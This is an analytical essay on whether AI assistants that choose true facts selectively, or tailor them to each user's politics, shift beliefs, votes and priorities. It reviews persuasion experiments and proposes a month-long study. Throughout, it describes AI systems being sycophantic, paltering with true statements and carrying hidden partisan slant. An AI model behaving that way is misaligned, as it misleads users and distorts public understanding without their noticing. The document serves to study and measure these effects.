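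Counting also treats every fact as equally important. Suppose both users hear the same three pieces of good news. The left-leaning user also hears about bus fares and the late school repairs, while the right-leaning user hears about the burst main and the phantom road repairs. Each hears three facts that help the left and two that help the right, so the tailoring score is zero. But if the burst main and the phantom repairs each count four times as much as the other facts, the right-leaning user's slant becomes (3 − 8) / 11, or −0.45. The left-leaning user's stays at 0.2, and the tailoring score rises to 0.65.

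People would disagree about those weights, and sometimes about which side a fact helps. Researchers could ask supporters of both parties to rate each fact before the test and keep only the ones they broadly agree on. The result would depend less on a judge's impression of bias than existing scores do, because the judge would only have to decide whether an answer mentions a fact such as the burst main.

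## Do beliefs move when an assistant chooses the facts?

People change their minds after an AI system gives them one side of a question, whether in a text or a conversation. But only one of the experiments kept every example true and varied which ones people saw, and that experiment was a guessing game about numbers. In the largest political experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, and some of its claims were false.

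### True examples that fit the user's guess

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule they followed. Most people tested triples that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers that go up by two". The real rule was that the numbers increased, so these tests always seemed to confirm the narrower guess.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) let a chatbot choose the examples from which 557 participants tried to infer a rule about three numbers. The rule was that all three had to be even. Participants started with 2-4-6, and in each of three rounds they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

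For three groups, the researchers told the chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to show only triples that obeyed the true rule. If someone in the first group guessed "goes up by two", the chatbot showed triples that also fitted that guess, such as 8-10-12. In the second group, it showed triples that broke the person's guess, such as 2-8-14, and in the third it took triples from a fixed random list. For a fourth group, the chatbot had no instructions about which examples to choose.

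| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True examples from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| True examples that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| True examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The first three rows hold accuracy constant and vary only the selection. People who saw examples that fitted their guess grew more confident, although more than nine in ten of them were wrong. Random examples helped more people find the rule, but seven in ten still didn't find it, and mostly the examples made people doubt themselves. Of the people who saw random examples, 16 per cent never gave a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those who saw fitting examples. Some of those who dropped out may have given up because they were stuck, which would somewhat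 exaggerate the advantage of random examples.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that confidence can rise this way in someone who reasons perfectly well except for wrongly assuming that the assistant is fair. A fair assistant draws an example *d* from what actually happens, *p*(*d* | true process), while a sycophantic one draws it from what would happen if the user's guess *h*\* were right, *p*(*d* | *h*\*). The user treats both kinds of example alike, multiplying her belief in each hypothesis *h* by *p*(*d* | *h*). This is correct only if the assistant is fair, so her error is a form of selection neglect.

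In the earlier example of an official's record, each success multiplied the odds that she was good by 1.75, and each failure multiplied them by 0.5. Suppose the official is good, and her record contains 140 successes and 60 failures. A hundred users think she is equally likely to be good or poor. Half of them guess that she is good and half that she is poor, and each asks an assistant for 20 events from her record.

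The assistant gives the users who guessed "good" 14 successes and 6 failures, the usual proportions under a good official. It gives those who guessed "poor" 8 successes and 12 failures, the usual proportions under a poor one. Every event is real, but the two groups reach opposite conclusions:

- Users who guessed "good" reach odds of 1.75¹⁴ × 0.5⁶, or about 39 to 1, and are 98 per cent sure that she is good.
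- Users who guessed "poor" reach odds of 1.75⁸ × 0.5¹², or about 1 to 47, and are 98 per cent sure that she is poor.

Half of the users are right, the same proportion as before they asked. Their average belief that she is good is still about 50 per cent, but each user has gone from undecided to nearly certain. A fair sample of 20 events would typically have contained 14 successes and made all hundred users 98 per cent sure of the truth.

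The experiment took most participants about five minutes, and none of them had a stake in the answer. People bring their own facts and loyalties to political questions, which could make their beliefs harder to change. But Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be stronger in politics, because developers train models heavily to avoid offending people.

### Two summaries of the same search results

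Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closest to testing selection on a public issue. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the results. The researchers had told GPT-4o, which wrote the summaries, to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

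Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a benefits summary were 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and those who saw a harms summary were 0.40 points less favourable. The two summary groups differed by about 0.77 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. The harms summaries also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while the benefits summaries had no clear effect on either.

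The facts that each summary left out were elsewhere on the same page, and participants spent about the same time on pages with and without a summary. So the experiment tested selective emphasis rather than complete omission. It suggests that a one-sided summary can change people's opinions even when the rest of the evidence is on the same page.

The experiment by Xu and colleagues didn't quite hold accuracy constant. Both summaries drew on the same twelve results, but some of the material contained factual errors, which the researchers corrected afterwards. A summary of raw milk's benefits, for example, may repeat more false claims than a summary of its harms. The researchers also measured opinions only once, straight after people had seen the page. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but a single measurement can't show how any individual changed or how long the difference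 lasted.

### Mostly accurate claims for a false theory

It should be harder for a model to argue for something false if it can use only true facts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to the researchers' fact-checks.

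In two experiments, the model was free to lie. In a third, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

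The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, but that figure probably overstates how much of the rise lies had caused. In 15 per cent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it failed to promote it. Often it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, belief rose by between 7 and 8 points, which was 64 per cent of the rise with the standard version.

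Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A model can stress suspicious details, leave out the context that explains them, or place two true facts side by side so that they seem connected.

The figure of 7 or 8 points is only a rough guide to what selection can do. The researchers made the claims more accurate but didn't hold accuracy constant, and about one claim in 17 was still false. They also recruited participants separately for each experiment. The model may have been more willing to promote theories with more true evidence in their favour, and the figure leaves out the rest.

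The experiments also suggest that the selective use of true facts would be harder to correct than lying. After the first two experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell below its starting level. When every claim is accurate, a fact-checker has no false statement to rebut and has to supply the missing context.

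### Assistants with a hidden partisan slant

In an older experiment, people could ask a slanted assistant whatever they liked. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers used hidden instructions to make GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral, and didn't warn participants that it might be biased.

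In one task, participants played the mayor of a city and divided leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

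The other task covered obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The slanted models often moved people's opinions further than the neutral model did, even when the slant went against the person's own party. But on the two subjects that liberals tend to support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model, though not meant to be slanted, had already moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. Perhaps these policies sound reasonable to people hearing of them for the first time.

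People used the model in this task much as they would use a search engine. About 81 per cent of first messages asked what the subject was, and only about 6 per cent of participants wanted the model's opinion. That makes the experiment more like ordinary use than most research on AI persuasion. Fisher and colleagues found that the conservative model's replies focused more on safety and the liberal model's more on fairness, but they didn't analyse the accuracy of the models' claims, so false statements may also have contributed to the effects.

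### AI systems with orders to persuade

The largest experiments are further from ordinary use, because the AI argued for a position the researchers had chosen. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three British experiments with 76,977 participants in total. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

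The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

Overall, fact-checks rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions were less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when its instructions stressed facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The model may have run short of good evidence and used bad evidence instead, but the study didn't test this.

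*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

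The AI systems made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made only about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Having fewer claims probably explains much of the drop in persuasiveness, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the effects of slower replies and shorter messages.

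Neither study suggests that people have to hear false claims to change their minds. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted a condition's effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

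This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which an instruction to be accurate made the model much less persuasive. But most policy questions have true facts on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has far fewer in its favour. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, an honest model should lose most of its persuasiveness only where it runs out of favourable facts. It could probably find plenty of them about a mayor with a mixed record.

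In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, including arguments about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

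In all three countries, however, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that this can happen even when models are explicitly told to be truthful. So even if an experiment gives a model the same instructions for both sides, the arguments it produces may differ in how many false claims they contain as well as in which facts they mention.

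### How long do the changes last?

One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. According to a summary of Lin and colleagues' election study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer in their 2026 study, contacting participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining AI effect suggests that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

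The experiments closest to pure selection measured only immediate effects. Nobody checked later whether the people who played the number game, read the search summaries or used the partisan models still held the same beliefs.

### Do people notice the slant?

Of the people who used one of Fisher and colleagues' slanted models, 54 per cent said it was probably or definitely biased. Their views shifted about as much as those of the people who hadn't noticed. This doesn't prove that noticing is useless, because fewer than 200 people used a slanted model and the researchers couldn't randomly assign anyone to notice. Some people might also have noticed the bias because they felt the model influencing them. In the election experiments, the AI persuaded participants even though they knew in advance that it would try to.

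In the first two conspiracy experiments, people thought the model that promoted a theory was about as biased as the one that debunked it, and they said the promoting model gave them more new information and better arguments. People in the 2026 persuasion experiments couldn't tell when an AI or a person was misinforming them. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

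These questions mostly concern bias or lying rather than missing facts. Xu and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the AI summary they had read, and found no clear difference in trust between those who read only about benefits and those who read only about harms. None of these experiments seems to have asked people what they thought the AI had left out.

A slant towards the user's own views may be even harder to notice. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Myra Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased. They also cite an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues, in which brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Those participants rated the flattering answers better and were more willing to use the system again.

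### What might an ordinary answer do?

An ordinary assistant isn't told to win an argument, and few people talk to one for nine minutes about a single policy. A typical answer about the mayor might contain five facts, while a persuasive AI in these experiments could make more than 30 claims for one side. At 0.3 points per claim, five extra one-sided facts would move opinion by 1.5 points. This is a very rough guess, because the 0.3 comes from comparing whole strategies rather than from adding facts one at a time.

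A single answer could also shift beliefs more than this suggests. In the 2025 experiments, reading a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation. Many ordinary answers are about that long. But users can ask follow-up questions, and participants in the partisan-model experiment often asked for the pros and cons. Such questions help only if the assistant then supplies the facts it had left out.

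The persuasion experiments provide less evidence about an assistant that fits its facts to each user. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising arguments increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points. But they told the model which conclusion to argue for and let it tailor only how it argued. An assistant that tailors its facts to please each user would change the conclusion too, for example by telling the mayor's supporters that they had been right.

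Those supporters have little room to move on a scale of approval for the mayor, so a persuasion experiment might record almost no effect. Their confidence could still rise, as participants' confidence did in the number game. In that experiment, the chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose most resembled an ordinary assistant, and it made people about as overconfident as the chatbot that deliberately confirmed their guesses.

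## Which findings from news should hold for assistants?

Selective reporting in partisan news affects what people believe about events more than which party they support, and this finding should hold for AI assistants with little change. Other findings depend on features of television that assistants only partly share, such as a nightly line-up that the viewer didn't choose. No published experiment seems to have given people true but selective answers from an assistant for several weeks and then followed up with them, so the table contains predictions.

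| Finding about news | What it depends on | Do assistants meet the condition? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about events move more than party loyalty or votes | People know less about events than about which side they are on | Yes | The same pattern, except in elections where party gives little guidance |
| Effects fade when exposure stops, and regular exposure renews them | People keep meeting the same slant on the same subject | For few users so far | Single answers fade, while daily briefings add up |
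| Omission works best on facts people meet nowhere else | People have no other source | On some subjects | Larger effects on local, foreign and obscure subjects |
| Few people seek out the other side | The gap is hard to notice, or filling it takes effort | Asking is easy, but noticing is no easier | Users check claims they have heard but rarely ask what is missing |
| More coverage makes an issue seem more important | The source picks the topics | In briefings and summaries more than in answers | Weak agenda setting in answers, stronger in briefings |

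### How many people get news from AI?

Few people use chatbots for news, and even fewer rely on them. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 per cent of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news.

A later survey, for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covered 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September. According to *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), from the Portuguese news site ECO, 8 per cent had used generative AI for news in the previous week. In the six countries surveyed every year, the share rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025 and 9 per cent in 2026. In the United States it was 12 per cent, comparable to CNN's online reach.

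It is less clear how fast American use is growing. Press Gazette reports that the institute's June figures showed no increase in Britain or the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* reports that 13 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots to get news in a February survey by Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in an earlier Pew survey, 9 per cent did so often or sometimes and another 16 per cent rarely. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show a trend.

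Many more people read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 20 per cent of people in the nine-country survey had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week.

### Beliefs, party loyalty and votes

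In Broockman and Kalla's experiment, a month of CNN changed what Fox News viewers believed about the pandemic and about Biden's supporters, but they remained Republicans. Most people learn about such events second-hand, so a source that omits a fact can easily leave them with a false belief. Party loyalty is harder to change, partly because friends, family and years of voting the same way reinforce it.

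Assistants meet this condition because people ask them about things they don't know. In October 2026, 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of these users, 76 per cent wanted information about candidates' positions and 65 per cent about their lives and careers. An assistant that left out a candidate's least popular position could mislead these users about her without changing how they feel about her party.

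But 40 per cent of the same group, or about 3 in every 100 adults, asked for suggestions on how to vote. That matters most when party loyalty doesn't settle the choice, as in a primary or a local election. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in the open primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than City Council member Nithya Raman. The voter's opposition to Pratt didn't give her a reason to prefer either of these rivals, so a one-sided account of them could have decided her vote.

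We should therefore expect assistants to rarely change which party people vote for, but they may change which of a party's candidates people choose. Experiments in which an AI argued for a candidate did change people's preferences between parties, but researchers had told the AI to persuade.

### How often does a user meet the same slant?

If regular exposure renews beliefs, as Broockman and Kalla think, it matters a great deal how often a user asks. Suppose that one slanted answer about the mayor moves a user's opinion of her by half a point, and that half of any change disappears each week. If the user asks about the mayor once every four weeks, the effect never gets much above half a point, because almost all of it has gone before she asks again. If she asks once a week, it builds up to 1 point. If she asks every day, it builds up to about 5.3 points:

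0.5 / (1 − 0.5^(1/7)) ≈ 5.3

That calculation assumes that the tenth answer moves her as much as the first, which is unlikely if the facts are the same. It also assumes that she keeps asking about the mayor. Fox News covered the protests night after night whether or not its viewers wanted to hear about them, but someone who asks an assistant about the mayor one day may ask about a rash the next. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to Gottfried and colleagues, but far fewer get news from them. For most users, the effect of a slanted answer about politics should fade, as the effects of CNN did.

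A daily news briefing is different because it can return to the same subject without being asked. Memory could also let an assistant repeat a slant across different subjects. An assistant that remembers a user's politics could favour her side when she asks about the mayor, then a tax, then a strike. She might hear each fact only once, but the answers would regularly reinforce her impression that her side governs well.

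### Facts that users meet nowhere else

Omitting a fact does little harm to people who hear it from someone else. Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 users about the mayor's year without mentioning the burst main or the phantom road repairs. If 90 per cent of them already know about the burst main but only 20 per cent know about the repairs, omitting the burst main can mislead at most 100 people, while omitting the repairs can mislead up to 800.

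People who use AI for news mostly have other sources. The Reuters Institute found that 18 per cent of the heaviest news consumers used chatbots for news each week, compared with 7 per cent of people who got news once a day. An assistant's omissions should rarely leave these users uninformed about big national stories. They should matter more on subjects that few outlets cover, such as a school board election, a foreign court case or an audit of road repairs. In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, slanted assistants changed people's opinions on obscure policies, although some of the assistants' claims may have been false.

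This could change if people begin to use assistants instead of other sources. ECO reports that among users of generative AI, the share who said they now used search engines less was 13 percentage points larger than the share who said they used them more. For news sites, the difference was 3 points. So far, assistants seem to be replacing searches more than visits to news sites, but a search page shows several headlines side by side, and a single answer may not.

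### Will users ask for the other side?

To hear CNN's version of events, Fox News viewers had to spend an hour of the evening watching presenters they disliked, and few kept watching once the payments ended. An assistant's user can get the opposing facts by typing one sentence, without visiting a source she distrusts.

In the nine-country survey, 49 per cent of people who used AI for news had asked it a follow-up question about a story, more than had used it for any other purpose. But a follow-up question usually starts from something in the first answer. A user who has heard about the new tram line may ask when the next one opens, which won't lead her to the burst main. Asking what went badly this year would lead her to it, but she has to suspect that something did. None of these surveys measured how often people request the other side's facts.

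Checking a claim is easier than noticing an omission, and such checking seems to be common. In Pew Research Center's October survey, 71 per cent of those using chatbots for election information had checked the accuracy of something they had heard or read elsewhere. Checking helps only if someone, such as a friend, has already mentioned the phantom repairs.

Links to sources give users another way to find what an answer left out. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and regions, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. People may exaggerate how often they click, and what they find depends on the links they get. In Hagar's test of six models, all with the same ten articles to draw on, Claude models cited about seven in an average answer and GPT models about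 three.

Trust may also discourage checking. ECO reports that 72 per cent of people who used AI for news said they trusted the answers. More AI users than television viewers should still come across the other side's facts, but mostly by checking something they had already heard.

### Who picks the topic?

In the New Haven experiments, people saw extra stories about defence without having asked for them. Someone who asks an assistant about the city's schools probably already cares about schools, so the answer can't do much to make her see them as important.

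How much the assistant decides depends on the question. "How long was the water off?" has one answer. When asked "How did the mayor do this year?", the assistant has to choose among crime, water, housing and trams, and its choice suggests which of these a mayor should be judged on. When asked "What happened today?", it chooses all the topics, as a news editor does. This last kind of question is common. In the nine-country survey, 46 per cent of those who used AI for news had asked for the latest news.

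Briefings could also reach people who don't ask questions about politics. Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* reports that Americans are about evenly split between those who seek out news and those who usually come across it. People who come across news on a phone's home screen or above their search results leave the choice of stories to whoever designed the software. The same newsletter reports that Apple has made agreements with more than 20 news organisations, including CNN and the conservative channel Newsmax, to supply its assistant, Siri. This range of suppliers makes it possible to offer both sides' stories, but a morning briefing has room for only a few, so the software still has to select them.

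A briefing tailored to each user would also set a different agenda for each one. If an assistant sent crime stories to people who already worried about crime and water stories to people who already worried about water, the two groups' priorities would move further apart.

### Who can see what was left out?

Broockman and Kalla could count how many words Fox News spent on COVID-19 because anyone can record a broadcast. Rival channels can also record it and criticise any omissions on air. But only the user sees an assistant's answer, so if it leaves out the burst main, no rival can point this out, and the user can't tell whether her neighbour got the same answer.

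This weakens one of the pressures that economists expect to limit slant, because an omission that no one can discover does little harm to a source's reputation. Even a large change in an assistant's behavior can be hard to see. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and found that the newer one had stopped agreeing with liberal users about abortion but still agreed with conservative ones. He points out that a single score for the product's political bias would have missed this change.

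Slant is easier to test in assistants than in editors because researchers can repeat a question and change one detail. They can give an assistant an invented mayor's record, change only her party, and ask for a summary a thousand times, whereas nobody can rerun September 2020 with a Democrat in the White House to see how an editor would cover it. Tests that change the user's party instead will miss some tailoring, because an account created for research has none of the history that an assistant may hold about a long-time user.

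### One slant for everyone, or one for each user?

Using the same slant for every user would change public opinion differently from fitting the slant to each user. Suppose half of a city's residents support the mayor and rate her 70 out of 100, the other half are critics and rate her 30, and slanted answers can move anyone by 4 points.

| Answers people get | Supporters' rating | Critics' rating | Average | Gap between the groups |
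|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slant | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Slanted towards the mayor for everyone | 74 | 34 | 54 | 40 |
| Slanted towards each user's side | 74 | 26 | 50 | 48 |

A slant for everyone raises the average and leaves the gap alone. A slant fitted to each user widens the gap by twice the individual change and leaves the average alone, but only because the two groups are the same size. Let *m* be the change that a common slant causes in everyone, *t* the change that tailoring causes towards each user's own side, and *p* the share of users who support the mayor. Then:

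change in average = *m* + (2*p* − 1)*t*

change in gap = 2*t*

If 60 per cent of users support the mayor, and tailoring raises her rating by 4 points among them and lowers it by 4 points among the 40 per cent who oppose her, her average rating rises by 0.8 points (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4). Tailoring therefore gives a slight advantage to whichever side has more users.

Real assistants seem to combine a general slant with tailoring to the user. Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer from −1 (all from left-leaning publishers) to +1 (all from right-leaning publishers). Without information about the user, all six models gave sources that leaned left on average, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36. A note that the user was a Republican moved the average score to the right by 0.125, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the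 user was a Democrat moved it to the left by 0.035, too little to distinguish from chance. Taking both figures at face value, tailoring opened a gap of 0.16 between the sources that Republicans and Democrats received.

But because the models started out on the left, tailoring made the Republicans' sources more balanced. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, went from −0.36 to about −0.12. A developer who removed the tailoring but left the common slant in place would give Republicans less balanced sources than before. The common slant isn't limited to these models or to citations. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), raters on the liberal side of political issues approved of AI answers more than raters on the conservative side did for every model except Grok, although the lean varied by issue.

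Hagar measured sources and the approval study measured ratings, so neither shows how far users' beliefs would move. But they suggest that *m* and *t* are both above zero for some current assistants.

### A few assistants for audiences that channels once divided

Fox News and CNN have audiences divided by party, but general-purpose assistants mostly don't so far. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 per cent of American adults use ChatGPT, so it must have many users in both parties. About a quarter use Gemini, and one in ten or fewer use Grok or Claude.

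The leading models also tend to agree with one another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 19 of them a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. On average, two models gave the same answer 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for two politicians from the same Swiss party. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 proposals from the 2026 Swedish election campaign and found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, while Grok's differed.

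Models that share opinions don't necessarily leave out the same facts, but if they do, comparing their answers won't reveal the omission. A Fox News viewer could learn about infection rates abroad from CNN because CNN had different reasons for choosing stories. Someone who gets the same incomplete answer from ChatGPT and Gemini may take the second as confirmation of the first. For now, the total effect is small because a limited number of people get news from assistants. If 12 per cent of the public used assistants with a common slant, and that slant moved each user's opinion by 4 points, the public's average opinion would move by about half a point.

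Users could still divide among assistants by party, as viewers do among news channels. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even though participants earned money for accurate answers.

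The researchers then tested what might happen if developers trained each model on its own users' feedback. They trained one copy of each model on simulated feedback from a 90 per cent Democratic audience and another copy on simulated feedback from a 90 per cent Republican audience. The two copies then gave different answers to 12 to 41 per cent of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the model. The difference could keep growing if such models attracted still more one-sided audiences. In a smaller test with one model, mixing the two audiences' feedback cut the disagreement from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent of questions.

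Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90 per cent audiences to make any effect easy to see, and real audiences are probably more mixed. The models were also much smaller than those behind commercial assistants. The experiment shows that sorting could make assistants diverge politically, but it doesn't show that this has happened. If it did happen, a Republican might choose a right-leaning assistant and then get answers slanted further towards her own views.

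### An experiment to test the predictions

Researchers could adapt Broockman and Kalla's design for assistants. If they controlled the assistant, they could change only which facts people get, whereas switching channels changes other things too.

They would begin with a large bank of verified facts about current events, which supporters of both parties had rated for slant and importance. Participants would report their politics, beliefs and priorities in a first survey. For the next month, they would use the same assistant every day, in one of two randomly assigned versions:

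- **Balanced:** the assistant picks five facts for each answer by importance alone.
- **Tailored:** it picks five facts of similar importance, four of which help the participant's own side.

Both versions would use the same neutral tone and give no opinions. Both would supply the other side's facts if a participant asked for them directly, and the researchers would record how often participants did so. Half of each group would get a morning briefing and the other half would only ask questions, to test whether agenda setting is stronger when the assistant picks the topics.

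Month-long studies of this kind are feasible. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. That minimum adds up to 2 hours and 20 minutes, about a tenth of the time the Fox News viewers spent watching CNN. A slanted assistant could therefore have smaller effects than CNN did, in which case the experiment would need more people to detect them.

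For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, with the usual 5 per cent two-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,900 people to finish with two groups of 1,570. Adjusting for people's answers in the first survey would roughly halve that number if those answers had a correlation of about 0.7 with the later ones.

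The researchers would have to score each participant by whether their opinion moved towards their own side. Comparing the two groups' average opinion of the mayor could hide a strong effect, because shifts among her supporters and critics would cancel each other out. A third group of the same size, given answers that all favoured one party, would show how a common slant compares.

After a month, everyone would answer a second survey about facts, priorities, politicians, party loyalty and how they planned to vote. The researchers would then split the tailored group at random. Half would keep the tailored version for two more months and half would switch to the balanced one, and the researchers would compare them in a final survey. If repeated exposure sustains the beliefs, they should fade only in the half that switched. If the two halves stayed equally far from the balanced group, repeated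 exposure would matter less than Broockman and Kalla suppose. With about 785 people in each half, the comparison could detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations.

A study of 1,570 people would still be too small to detect a small effect on votes. On a question that divides people evenly, detecting a change of 2 percentage points would take about 9,800 people per group. A result of "no effect on votes" would therefore mean little more than it did in 2020.

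The experiment would also deliberately mislead participants, even though every sentence they read would be true. The researchers could avoid running it in the weeks before an election, and after the final survey they could send each participant the most important facts the assistant had left out. Paid volunteers who must use an assistant every day also aren't typical users, and they may read more carefully than someone who casually asks about the mayor.
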